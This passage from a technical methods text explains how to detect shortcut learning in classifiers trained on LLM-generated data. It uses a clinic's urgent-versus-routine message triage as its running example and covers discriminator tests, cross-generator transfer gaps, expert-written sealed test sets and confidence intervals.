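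As a follow-up test, developers check whether the discriminator's score predicts the label within the generated set. They run the discriminator on generated messages that it did not train on and record how strongly it classifies each one as generated. They then compute the AUC of this score for ranking urgent messages above routine ones. A discriminator that uses only typing mistakes has an AUC of 0.50. One that weighs both typing mistakes and message endings by their odds has an AUC of about 0.94, provided that the two features are unrelated. Both discriminators are 90% accurate at telling real messages from generated ones, so developers could not detect the shortcut from accuracy alone.

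A dataset with an AUC near 0.5 can still contain artifacts that reveal the label. Suppose the urgent messages end with "Should I come in?" and the routine ones with "No rush at all", and real patients seldom write either. The discriminator would give high scores to both kinds of message, so its scores would not separate urgent from routine, even though the endings reveal every label. Developers therefore still need the word counts and partial-input baselines.

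The test also misses shortcuts that don't reveal whether a case is real or generated. If 13% of real patients asked whether to come in, the question would be equally common in both sets, so it wouldn't help the discriminator tell them apart. But the question would still predict urgency among the generated messages.

When developers mix real and generated messages, however, the source varies within the training data. Suppose a clinic has 950 routine and 50 urgent real messages and adds 900 generated urgent ones to balance the classes. At the rates in the table, a student model could get 88% of the training labels right by calling a message urgent whenever it has no typing mistakes.

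Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer describe this problem in image recognition in *From Fake to Real* (2023). If most real photos of landbirds show them on land, developers may add generated photos of landbirds on water. A model that can recognize generated images may then learn to label a bird on water as a landbird if the image is generated and as a waterbird if it is real. They prove that when label and background are linked in the real data, adding generated images cannot make the label independent of background and source together. They instead train first on a balanced set of generated images and then on real images, so each stage uses only one source. This improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 20% over earlier methods.

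### When detection is nearly perfect

A discriminator can tell real cases from generated ones by details unrelated to quality. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested image generators of varying quality, and their discriminators reached near-perfect accuracy on every generator. Faint checkerboard patterns were enough to identify even the good images as generated. The two researchers got more useful rankings of the generators after replacing the raw pixels with features from a network trained on natural photographs.

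Detection can also be too easy when the real and generated texts are different types of document. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) compared financial-risk texts from seven language models with passages from company filings. The classifier's AUC was above 0.9999, even after another model had rewritten the generated texts in the style of the filings. But the generated texts were summaries and the human ones were extracts, so the classifier may have been telling summaries from extracts rather than generated text from human text.

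Armstrong also tested whether provenance helps in choosing training data. In each of three rounds, a language model wrote 160 texts and was trained on the half that a selection rule kept. One rule kept the texts that a source classifier linked least confidently to a known source. Another kept the texts that were most predictable to a reference model, and a control rule chose at random. Training on its own output made the model steadily worse at predicting human text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 7.37 points per round under the provenance rule, 7.54 under the predictability rule and 7.39 under random choice. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.5 points, and it measured text prediction rather than labelling, so it can't show that provenance is useless for choosing a student's training data.

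Near-perfect detection does matter, though, because a model's score on generated data guarantees nothing about its score on real data when the two distributions do not overlap. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) notes that a perfect discriminator exists exactly when there is no overlap. In one of its experiments, a classifier was deliberately trained on correctly labelled generated data and wrongly labelled real data. It performed poorly on real data, but tests on generated data alone could not reveal this. For models trained only on generated data, however, the error on generated cases gave at least a rough indication of the error on real ones.

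### When detection is no better than chance

*LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026) asks language models to judge whether tables of data are real, and treats accuracy near 50% as evidence that the generated tables are indistinguishable from real ones. By the formula above, 50% accuracy shows only that TV is at least zero, and the discriminator may be weak. Kapar and colleagues compared three kinds of discriminator on eleven datasets and six generators, and found that tuned tree ensembles consistently detected more than logistic regression did.

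People can also be bad at telling real cases from generated ones. For *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) collected undergraduate game-theory problems from instructors at five universities and had GPT-5 write others, some from a short prompt and some from a long one. To give all the problems the same style, they had Gemini 3.0 Pro reduce each one to a terse summary of its content, then write a new problem from the summary. The evaluators, 35 economics PhD students and 32 undergraduates who had taken game theory, each judged 40 problems and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Their average accuracy was 50.9%.

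A logistic regression on nine simple features, such as counts of words and equations, reached 67% to 70% accuracy on held-out problems. By the formula, 70% implies a TV of at least 0.40, before allowing for sampling error, while the evaluators' 50.9% implies only at least 0.02. The most consistent signal was the ratio of solution length to problem length, which averaged 2.27 for the instructors' problems and 1.66 to 1.96 for GPT-5's. Gemini wrote all the solutions, so the instructors' problems apparently required more reasoning per word of set-up. That is a difference in content, which the style normalizer was supposed to preserve.

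Golub and colleagues also report that the evaluators' 2,680 pooled answers do distinguish the two sources (p = 0.014). This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The test compared the evaluators' accuracy of 50.9% with an average of 48.8% under random relabelling, and 50.9% would be unremarkable compared with 50%. The result was also significant only when the pooled answers covered problems from both prompts. Accuracy was somewhat higher, at 53.4%, among answers from evaluators who saw the solutions and had at least medium confidence.

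A clinic could similarly rewrite its real and generated messages in one voice. If a discriminator could still tell them apart, the difference would more likely be in what the messages describe, such as one set having few or no calm messages about dangerous symptoms.

### Whether closer to real means more useful

Developers may want to choose the generator whose texts are hardest to distinguish from real ones. In their patent study, Yousefiramandi and Cooney tested whether closeness to real texts predicts usefulness. They turned each text into an embedding vector and measured the distance between the generated and real sets with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is larger when the sets differ more. They compared 14 generated datasets for each amount of real training data. Seven generator set-ups each produced one set of new texts and one set of paraphrases of real patents.

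| Real training patents | Correlation between distance and classification gain |
|---|---|
| 165 | +0.95 |
| 781 | −0.50 |
| 1,409 | −0.73 |
| 9,566 | −0.05 |

With only 165 real patents for training, the generated datasets that least resembled real patents helped the most, mainly because they were larger. The about 25,000 new texts were further from real patents than the about 410 paraphrases were (an average maximum mean discrepancy of 0.071 against 0.028). BERT-for-Patents scored zero when its added data consisted of paraphrases. With 1,409 real patents, training examples were less scarce and closer texts helped more. With 9,566, generated data made little difference, however closely it resembled real patents.

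Each correlation is based on only 14 datasets, but the reversal from +0.95 to −0.73 is far larger than chance would explain. A developer with very few real cases could therefore pick the worse dataset by choosing the one closest to real text.

### Traces of generated data in a trained classifier

A student's behaviour can also show that it trained on generated data. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for auditors who can query a classifier but can't see its training data. The auditor sends the classifier 200 generated texts and averages the probability it gives to each text's intended label. A high average suggests that the classifier trained on generated text. To set the threshold, the auditor trains 20 reference classifiers, half on real data only and half on partly or wholly generated data.

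Wu and colleagues tested this audit on small BERT-type classifiers for film reviews, news topics and spam. It was correct for 86.8% of the classifiers, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the auditor had access to a classifier's internals and optimized the inputs instead of using ordinary text. With real texts as queries, accuracy was 93.2% when the training data were entirely generated, but only 67.5% when they were a mixture of real text and text generated by one language model.

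Wu and colleagues attribute the signal to label-first generation, which makes the classes more distinct than in real text. A classifier trained on such texts is more confident about them. The extra confidence does not necessarily mean worse judgment. Wu and colleagues made sure that the classifiers trained on generated data performed about as well on the test sets as those trained on real data. If a clinic buys a finished classifier and the audit is positive, the clinic has good reason to ask the vendor for results on real messages, but no evidence yet that the classifier learned a shortcut.

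## Testing on cases from a different generator

A clinic with no real messages can't train a discriminator to tell them from generated ones, but it can test the student on messages that a second generator wrote under the same policy. If the student learned the nurses' rule, it should do well on these too. If it learned the first generator's habits instead, such as the closing question, its score should fall.

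### The cross-generator matrix

The design comes from image recognition. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier on each of six photo collections and tested each classifier on all six. Their car classifiers had a mean average precision of 53.4% on photos from their own collection, but 27.5% on photos from the other five.

For generated cases, the procedure has four steps:

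1. Give every generator the same policy and collect training and test cases from each.
2. Train a separate copy of the student on each generator's training cases.
3. Test every student on every generator's test cases.
4. Enter the accuracies in a matrix, with a row for each training generator and a column for each test generator.

Write $A_{ij}$ for the accuracy of the student trained on generator $i$ and tested on generator $j$. With $k$ generators, the *transfer gap* is the mean accuracy on the diagonal minus the mean accuracy off it:

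$$G=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}A_{ii}-\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}A_{ij}$$

Suppose the clinic uses three generators and gets these (invented) accuracies:

| Student trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 74% | 90% |
| B | 80% | 95% | 88% |
| C | 78% | 70% | 97% |

The diagonal averages 96% and the other six cells average 80%, so the transfer gap is 16 points.

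Comparing students within a column is safer than comparing them along a row. On tests from other generators, student B averages 84% and student A 82%, but A's average includes B's test, which is the hardest of the three. On C's test, which comes from a generator neither student was trained on, A does slightly better. The transfer gap avoids this problem because every test set counts equally in both averages. If B's cases were ten points harder for every student, the gap would stay the same.

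A row can mislead when the test sets differ in difficulty. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of AI-written text on two benchmarks, PAN and COLING. One type of detector, trained on COLING, had an F1 score of 79 on both benchmarks, so it seemed to lose nothing by moving to PAN. But the same type of detector trained on PAN scored 97 there, 18 points higher. The COLING-trained detector's score held up only because PAN is an easier test.

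### What to hold fixed

A student can fail on another generator's cases for reasons unrelated to artifacts. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, show how large these effects can be. They had seven language models each write a counterpart to every human text, on the same topic and of similar length, and trained a separate detector for each model. The detectors were nearly perfect on their own model's text, but those trained on Qwen or Solar did poorly on text from Llama. Transfer between the other models was more stable.

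Xia and colleagues also kept the language model the same and changed the topic or the prompt. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news articles. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when either the training prompt or the test prompt, but not both, contained three human-written examples. A new prompt can therefore make a partly new generator, even with the same language model.

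The clinic's generators should all use the same policy text and the same list of complaints, ages and medical histories, and each should write the same number of messages, with the same share urgent. Difficulty is harder to match. If A writes mostly obvious emergencies, the student trained on them sees few subtle ones and may fail on B's cases even if it learned no artifacts. The nurses can rate the difficulty of a sample from each generator so that developers can compare scores on cases of similar difficulty.

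Developers should also choose each student's decision threshold before the test, using validation cases from its own generator. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written Chinese text, instead picks the best threshold for every cell using that cell's test labels. This hides any loss caused by differences in the right threshold between generators. A clinic can't set its threshold this way because it would already need to know the answers.

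Finally, each student needs several training runs. In *SynthSentry* (2026), leaving one model family out of calibration raised a detector's AUC by 0.017, and leaving out another lowered it by 0.080. Repeated runs with different random seeds differed by 0.05 to 0.15, so either change could be due to the seed.

### Why experts should check the test labels

Two generators can apply the same policy differently. Suppose A labels rib pain urgent even when a doctor has already checked it, and B labels it routine. A model trained on A's cases will then lose marks on B's, even if it relies on no wording cues. Torralba and Efros list inconsistent labels, such as "grass" in one photo collection and "lawn" in another, among the likely causes of poor transfer. In Proebsting and Poliak's inference data, label accuracy differed by as much as 17 points between generators, which could produce a sizeable gap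 in scores on its own.

The nurses should therefore label a random sample of each generator's test cases without seeing the generator's labels, and developers should score every student against the nurses' answers. A student that copied its generator's mistakes will then lose marks on that generator's cases too, which lowers the diagonal scores that the generator's labels would have inflated. With 300 cases per generator, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, small enough to confirm a 16-point gap but not a three-point one.

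### Why a small gap proves less than a large one

If the gap is still large after these checks, the students have probably learned something specific to their generators. Suppose only A ends its urgent messages with "Should I come in?" A student that follows the closing-line rule would score about 96% on A's cases and little better than chance on B's and C's.

A small gap is much weaker evidence, because the generators may share a fault. If all three treat any frightening symptom as urgent, a student that follows the alarm-symptom rule could score 96% in every cell, with a transfer gap of zero, and still score only 79% on the nurses' own messages. Generators can also share habits of wording. The hypothesis-only classifiers in Proebsting and Poliak's study transferred better to other generators than to human writing.

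### How much generators have in common

Research on AI-text detectors gives some idea of how many traces different generators share. If a detector works on text from a language model that was absent from its training data, that model must leave some of the same traces as the models in that data. These traces indicate where a text came from, so they matter to the clinic's student only if they also predict urgency.

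In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) built a collection of English and Russian texts from 38 language models. In each of three experiments, they removed one model family from the detector's training data and tested the detector on a member of that family. The F1 score for AI-written text fell from 0.839 to 0.828 for DeepSeek and from 0.811 to 0.809 for Mistral, and rose from 0.872 to 0.877 for Llama. The DeepSeek result is weaker evidence of transfer because the test model was a version of Qwen fine-tuned on DeepSeek's output, and the collection includes other Qwen models. In a related task, finding the AI-written passages within a text, transfer was weaker to GPT-2 and CTRL, two older models that are not in the collection.

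A classifier can also transfer to generators released years later. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, trained a classifier only on text from GPT2-XL, a 2019 model. It reached a mean AUC of 0.949 on text from five newer open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. Classifiers trained on text from the newer models scored less than 0.002 higher.

Garcés Arias and colleagues suggest that the shared trace comes from how programs pick each next word. Common settings allow only the most likely candidates, while people often choose less likely words. A program limited to the ten most likely candidates could not have produced about 18% of the words and word pieces that human writers used. Three generators with such settings would all share this restriction, whichever companies made them. However, the classifier used only two measurements, the predictability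 of the text and the variety of its phrases. These gave it little chance to learn patterns specific to one model, so its good transfer is less surprising than it would be for a student that reads the whole text.

Pudasaini and colleagues found much less consistent transfer with detectors that used 30 linguistic features. They tested their best PAN detector and best COLING detector on text from three language models released after both collections. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that each detector misclassified as human.

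| Detector trained on | Missed from GPT-5.2 | Missed from Gemini 3 Pro | Missed from DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | 23.25% | 0.43% | 0.76% |
| COLING | 3.42% | 18.40% | 3.51% |

The PAN detector failed mainly on GPT-5.2 and the COLING detector mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, so neither model's text was harder for both detectors. The two detectors were also different types of classifier, which may explain part of the contrast. Because the test contained no human texts, a detector could do well by labelling nearly everything AI-written. In a sample of COLING test texts, the COLING detector labelled 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%) as AI-written, which makes its low error on GPT-5.2 less impressive and its failures on Gemini 3 Pro more surprising.

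A clinic that tests on just one other generator could therefore see excellent transfer or a serious failure, depending on which generator it picks. It should test on several generators from unrelated families and report every result, with separate error rates for urgent and routine messages.

### When each class comes from a different generator

Developers sometimes use a different source for each label. For example, if one language model refuses to write about overdoses, they might have another write the urgent messages. The student model can then get every label right by recognizing which model wrote the message.

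Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl (2024), in *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data*, showed a similar fault with photos of security stickers. Peeling off one of these stickers voids it and makes a grid pattern appear. They trained a classifier to tell genuine stickers from void ones, using real or generated photos for each class, and always tested it on real photos.

| Training photos of genuine stickers | Training photos of void stickers | Balanced accuracy |
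|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 91% |
| Generated | Real | 50–76% |
| Generated | Generated | 81–83% |

Replacing only the real photos of genuine stickers with generated ones did more harm than replacing the real photos of both genuine and void stickers. In the worst case, the classifier classified every test photo as void, because all the real photos in its training data showed void stickers. Two methods for removing the generators' traces did not help.

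Wimmer and colleagues warn that the same could happen if two different generators each supplied one class, but they did not test two different methods together. They did train a separate copy of the generator for each class, using the same method for both. Each copy left its own pattern in the images, which may be one reason fully generated training data still did worse than real photos.

A cross-generator matrix can miss this fault if all its datasets share it. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) used six language models to write wrong answers but took all the correct answers from existing benchmarks. A detector that had only learned to recognize language-model prose could do well on all six test sets. To reduce this risk, they added style guidelines to the prompts. The guidelines weakened the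 shortcut but did not remove it, bringing the wrong answers 7% to 12% closer to the correct ones on average, by their measures of distance between texts.

The clinic can test for the fault by swapping the writers. If A wrote the urgent training messages and B the routine ones, B would write the urgent test messages and A the routine ones. A student that judges only by the writer, and identifies the writer correctly 98% of the time, would score 98% on ordinary held-out messages and 2% on the swapped ones. To prevent the fault, developers should have every generator write cases for every label in the same proportions.

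### Training on several generators

Training on data from several generators should make it harder for a student model to rely on the artifacts of any one of them. Xie and colleagues combined data from several language models, kept the training set the same size, and report that their detectors then transferred better. However, the correct answers in every mixture still came from the benchmarks.

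*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) studied the effect of mixing sources on language models rather than classifiers. The study fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on answers to general questions. The answers were written by one Llama model, by four models from different families, or by people. Models trained on the four-source answers predicted human-written text better than those trained on answers from a single source.

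They also had the fine-tuned models judge pairs of news summaries. These are the results for the smaller model, where zero means no preference:

| Source of the training answers | Preference for Llama's summaries | Preference for generated over human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.558 |
| One generator | 0.193 | 0.368 |
| Four generators | 0.159 | 0.309 |
| People | −0.013 | −0.013 |

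Using four generators reduced both preferences slightly more than using one, but only human answers removed them. In the larger model, when the answers came from medium-sized or large generators, the preference for generated summaries fell only from 0.620 to between 0.608 and 0.613, whether there was one generator or four. This would be expected if mixing generators dilutes the patterns specific to each but leaves the ones they share.

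The comparison is confounded because the single generator was always a Llama model, like the models being fine-tuned, so adding other generators also reduced the amount of text from the model's own family. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of mixing styles. None of their tasks had expert labels.

A student trained on a mixture may also learn a separate cue for each generator and do well on cases from all of them, so developers need to test it on cases from a generator left out of training. The clinic could train a student on 4,000 messages from A and 4,000 from B, then test it on C's cases. The scores to beat are the 90% and 88% that the single-generator students reached on those cases.

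The student's model family can also matter. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model on text that various language models produced without any prompt. The student's own text improved its benchmark scores the most, followed by text from a larger Qwen2.5 model. Text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model with a different training recipe, helped less, and text from a Llama model often lowered the scores. The text's predictability to the student did not explain the difference, since Qwen and Llama texts with almost equal predictability had opposite effects.

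That experiment used general language models and unlabelled text, so the effect on a triage classifier may be smaller. Still, if the clinic's student and generator A are both Qwen models, the row for A may look better because related models can also pass on traits through training data. Developers can avoid this by choosing a student from a different model family than all the generators, or check for it by repeating the matrix with a second, unrelated student.

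## Building a test set of cases written by experts

The clinic also needs cases that no generator wrote, because generators can share a mistaken rule, such as treating every frightening symptom as urgent. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* proves that if a generator never produces some kinds of real case, no measurement on generated data can distinguish the best possible classifier from one that does as badly as possible on the missing kinds.

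### Writing and labelling the cases

The construction has seven steps:

1. Recruit writers who triage patients but have seen neither the generator's prompts nor its messages.
2. Draw a random sample of past contacts from the clinic's records and divide them among the writers at random.
3. Have each writer turn a contact into a message that such a patient might have sent, changing any details that could identify the real one.
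4. Give the messages to a second panel, whose members label them independently and note their reasons.
5. Have the panel discuss the messages on which its members disagree and settle on an answer where it can.
6. Seal the set, and choose the student, its decision threshold and the measures to report before anyone opens it.
7. Retire the set once its results have influenced the training data or the choice of student.

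Nurses who have read generated messages may imitate them, and a nurse who supplied the example in the prompt may well write that example again. The writers also work without a language model, since its suggestions could bring patterns from generated text into the test. Having ten nurses write 40 messages each is better than having two write 200 each, because each person's habits affect fewer messages.

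The clinic's records are a better source of topics than the nurses' memories or the generator's list of complaints, because they show what patients ask about. Nurses who choose their own topics will probably write about the dramatic patients they remember, and a test based on the generator's list would omit whatever the list omits. A random draw from the records will include few rare emergencies, so the test needs extra cases of those.

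Developers should not ask a nurse for "an urgent message". The crowd workers who wrote SNLI knew each label in advance and left cues to it. Nurses could do the same, for example by stating how long the symptom has lasted only when they mean the message to be urgent. Developers can run partial-input baselines on the nurses' messages too, though with 400 messages they will detect only strong cues.

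The second panel sees only the text. A writer may know from the records that a swollen calf turned out to be a clot, but the student gets only the message, so the label has to follow from the text. As in the cross-generator test, the panel also labels a sample of generated messages without seeing the generator's labels. Here, those messages are mixed at random with the nurses' messages.

In *Is Lunch Free Yet?*, Bexte and Zesch (2025) used a similar procedure to label answers to school science questions. Their three annotators first practised on student answers that already had labels. The labels they settled on matched the existing ones with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 to 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The annotators then labelled 750 generated answers in random order, without seeing which label the generator's prompt had requested. Each answer took the majority label, and the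 annotators discussed the 62 answers on which all three differed. Pairs of annotators agreed less on the generated answers (kappas of 0.31 to 0.59) than on the students' answers (0.45 to 0.91), so a clinic should report agreement separately for each source.

Sealing the test set also means keeping the generator away from the pool of cases that supplies the test. *RadAnnotate* (2026), a study of radiology reports, removed every report used as a seed for generation from its test set. Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Open Meditron*, separated the two less strictly. They trained medical language models on a corpus that was about 64% generated. Some of the generated cases imitated clinical vignettes from one part of an expert-written collection, and one of their tests used vignettes from another part. They acknowledge that their overlap check catches copied wording but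 not paraphrase.

A language model judge compared the trained model's answers on the test vignettes with those of the original model. Leaving the imitated vignettes out of training lowered the trained model's win rate from 79.6% to 75.5%. On HealthBench, a separate test with scoring criteria from physicians, it lowered the score only from 51.86 to 51.39. The two scales aren't comparable, but one would expect this pattern if the model had learned something about that particular collection of test vignettes from the generated ones.

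Each time developers look at the results, the set becomes a less reliable test. Suppose they train 20 versions of a student, all of them truly 85% accurate, and keep the one that scores best on 200 sealed cases. If the versions made unrelated errors, the winner would score nearly 90% on average, by luck alone. Similar versions share many errors, so the winner's score would be inflated less in practice. Asking the generator for extra training messages like the ones the student got wrong does more damage, because the score can then rise without any improvement on other messages. Developers who want to study individual errors can open 100 of the 400 messages and keep the other 300 sealed. Once they retire a set, they can use it as training data, and the nurses write the next one from new contacts.

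### How many cases the set needs

Suppose a student labels 170 of 200 cases correctly, or 85%. The usual 95% interval for the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of such cases is

$$0.85 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times 0.15}{200}} = 0.85 \pm 0.049,$$

or about 80% to 90%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it would take 800 cases.

This formula gives intervals that are too narrow for small test sets. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 cases, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a student gets a perfect score, the formula gives a margin of zero. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which standard software provides. For 170 out of 200, the Wilson interval runs from 79.4% to 89.3%, which is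 close to the formula's interval, so the choice matters little here.

The choice of formula matters more for the urgent messages alone if there are few of them. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a worked example in which a classifier finds 88% of 30 positive cases. The usual formula gives an interval of 76.3% to 99.6%, and Wilson's gives 71.9% to 95.5%. With either interval, the clinic could not tell whether the student misses one urgent patient in ten or one in five.

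Messages by the same nurse also resemble one another, so 200 messages from ten nurses carry less information than 200 from 200 nurses. If the student's results on two messages by the same nurse are correlated at 0.05, and each nurse supplies 20, the variance grows by a factor of $1+19\times 0.05=1.95$. The margin of error widens from 4.9 to 6.9 points. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for such clusters is unreliable in small samples, and suggest a Bayesian model that estimates each cluster's accuracy.

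Comparing two student models takes fewer cases if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose that, out of 200 messages, one model gets 170 right and the other 160. Only the first is right on 20 messages, and only the second on 10. If we treat the results as coming from separate samples, the five-point difference has a margin of error of 7.4 points. A paired analysis, which looks at the difference on each message, reduces the margin to 5.3 points. That is still larger than the difference, so the first model's lead could be luck.

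### Why a student may score lower on the nurses' messages

A drop from 96% on generated messages to 79% on messages written by nurses has several possible causes besides artifacts. The nurses' messages may be harder, with vaguer symptoms and more facts that point to different conclusions. They may also cover different topics. The labels may follow different standards, if the 96% measures agreement with the generator and the 79% measures agreement with the nurses.

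The effect of the label standard is the easiest to measure because the panel has labelled a sample of generated messages. Developers score the student on that sample against the panel's labels and see how much of the fall in score remains.

To estimate how much of the fall in accuracy comes from a different mix of topics, they can reweight the generated test. If $a_t$ is the student's accuracy on generated messages about topic $t$, and $q_t$ is that topic's share of the nurses' messages, the reweighted accuracy is $\sum_t q_t a_t$. Suppose the student scores 80% on medication questions and 97% on everything else. If medication questions make up 5% of the generated messages, its overall accuracy is about 96%. If they make up 30% of the nurses' messages, the reweighted accuracy is about 92%, so the different mix of topics explains about four points of the fall.

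To separate the effect of harder content from the effect of missing artifacts, an experiment must vary who supplied the facts of a case and who worded it. Nurses reword generated messages, and the generator rewords the nurses' messages, both keeping the facts. The panel checks that no rewrite has changed the correct label. A comparison model, trained on real cases, takes all the same tests. The scores below are invented and use the panel's labels. Under these labels, both students drop from 96% to 92% on generated messages, because their own errors and the generator's labelling errors fall on different messages.

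| Test | Student with closing-line rule | Student with alarm-symptom rule | Model trained on real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated messages | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Generated messages, reworded by nurses | 55% | 91% | 93% |
| Nurses' messages, reworded by the generator | 57% | 79% | 88% |
| Nurses' messages | 54% | 79% | 88% |

The closing-line student loses 37 points when nurses reword the generated messages without changing the facts, so it relied on wording. Rewording barely affects the alarm-symptom student, which loses points only when the facts come from the nurses. The comparison model also loses five points there, so perhaps five of the alarm-symptom student's 13 lost points reflect harder cases. The remaining eight-point loss suggests that it learned a worse rule about symptoms.

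This subtraction is rough because the comparison model trained on real cases. The nurses' facts are more familiar to it than to the students, so its five-point loss may understate how much harder the nurses' cases are. The clinic can also ask a few nurses outside the panel to label both sets and see how much their accuracy falls. A clinic with too few real cases to train a comparison model can rely on those outside nurses alone.

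The rewriting prompt should leave out the label. In the example, the generator isn't given the urgency labels and seldom adds "Should I come in?", so the closing-line student still scores only 57%. Developers could run a second version with the label in the prompt. If the score rose to 90%, they would know that the cue comes from label leakage rather than the generator's general style.

Rewriting can also change a score by itself. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, has human texts, generated texts on the same topics, a model's rewrites of the human texts, and the same model's rewrites of its own generated texts. The self-rewrites are a control that shows whether a second pass through the model is enough to change a detector's score. *ARB* has no generated texts reworded by people, the condition that exposes the closing-line student.

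Research on fake news shows why authorship shouldn't be tied to the label. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that detectors overfitted to features of machine-written fake news. The remedy was to add real news paraphrased by a language model, so that machine authorship no longer implied "fake". *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) tested 17 detectors on human-written articles and paraphrased versions of them. On one dataset, all 17 did best on the human-written fake news, but on another, several did better on versions paraphrased by GPT or Llama. Rewording can therefore raise or lower a detector's score, so developers shouldn't assume that human-written text is always the harder test.

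### Students trained on generated text and tested on real text

Apartsin and Aperstein distinguish tests on real text from tests on cases that people wrote for testing. Most available measurements use real text from existing datasets.

The best-known comparison is now a historical one. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 3,000 examples per label for ten tasks. They trained classifiers on equal amounts of real or generated text and tested all of them on real text. In one version the generator saw no real examples, and in another each prompt included a few. These are some of the macro-F1 scores for BERT:

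| Task | Trained on real text | Generated, no real examples in prompt | Generated, real examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 95.3% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Spam | 97.2% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 89.9% | 51.1% | 63.6% |
| Humor | 97.0% | 56.0% | 86.9% |

Crowd workers had ranked the ten tasks by how much they depend on personal interpretation. When trained on generated data without real examples, BERT lost between 3.4 and 6.4 points on the four most objective tasks and an average of 27.4 points on the six most subjective. Li and colleagues suggest that the generator could not cover the variety of real language on subjective tasks, where its texts were also the least diverse compared with real ones.

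Some of that loss may have another cause. The real humor data may have contained cues to how the dataset's makers collected funny and unfunny texts, and a student trained on generated text had no chance to learn those cues. When crowd workers relabelled a sample of the data, they agreed barely more than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06, where 1 is full agreement), yet BERT reproduced 97% of the dataset's labels after training on its real examples. Careless workers could also explain the low agreement. But a comparison model trained on real cases can learn shortcuts too, especially if its training and test cases come from the same collection. This gives the clinic a reason to test the comparison model on the nurses' new messages instead of on leftover archive messages.

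More recent studies find smaller gaps. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared generated and human-labelled examples in several languages. The two were equally useful up to about 100 examples, after which classifiers kept improving with human-labelled data but levelled off with generated data. At 400 examples, the gap was up to 5% in languages with plentiful text and up to 10% in others. In *RadAnnotate*, classifiers trained on generated radiology reports typically came within one or two F1 points of those trained on the same number of real reports. But its generator worked from real reports, so a clinic that has none can't expect the same result.

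Bexte and Zesch went furthest in finding out why generated data did worse. They trained models to sort students' answers to science questions into five categories, such as correct, partially correct and contradictory, and had DeepSeek-v2 write answers for each category. Their best model, which gives a new answer the label of the most similar training answer, reached a macro-F1 of 0.55 when trained on real answers and 0.28 when trained on generated ones. Always choosing the most common label gave 0.21.

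The relabelling exposed the main problem. Across the three questions they checked, only 392 of the 750 generated answers (52%) belonged to the category that the prompt had requested. For one question, just 12 of 50 supposedly correct answers were correct. They then retrained the same model with the annotators' labels and tested it on real answers to those three questions:

| Training data | Macro-F1 |
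|---|---|
| 40 real answers | 0.50 |
| 40 generated answers, requested labels | 0.20 |
| 40 generated answers, annotators' labels | 0.40 |
| 250 generated answers, requested labels | 0.06 |
| 250 generated answers, annotators' labels | 0.58 |

With 40 answers, correcting the labels recovered 0.20 of the 0.30 lost. The remaining 0.10 may reflect differences in the text, since the generated answers were about twice as long as the students' and used a much wider vocabulary. The relabelled set of 250 did better than the 40 real answers, but it was six times as large.

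The comparison with 250 answers overstates the benefit of relabelling, because relabelling also changed how often each category occurred. Bexte and Zesch therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of answers per category, and the corrected labels still gave better results. The exact scores are less certain, because each question had only 40 real test answers and some categories had just one, so a single answer could change the macro-F1 substantially.

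Generated cases can be good enough for ranking models. *Syn-STARTS* (2025) produced scenarios for START, a scheme for sorting casualties by urgency, and three clinical experts could not tell them from vignettes written by experts. Language models' accuracies on the two kinds of case had a correlation of 0.92. The correlation would be the same if every model scored 20 points lower on one of the sets, so it doesn't show that a model's accuracy on generated cases matches its accuracy on expert-written ones. The comparison also covered language models in general, not models trained on the same generator's cases, which may have learned its artifacts.

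### Tests further from the training data

Unlike the training data, an expert-written test set contains judgments supplied by experts, and its cases differ from those the student has seen. Recent experiments on the behaviour of AI assistants are relevant to the second difference.

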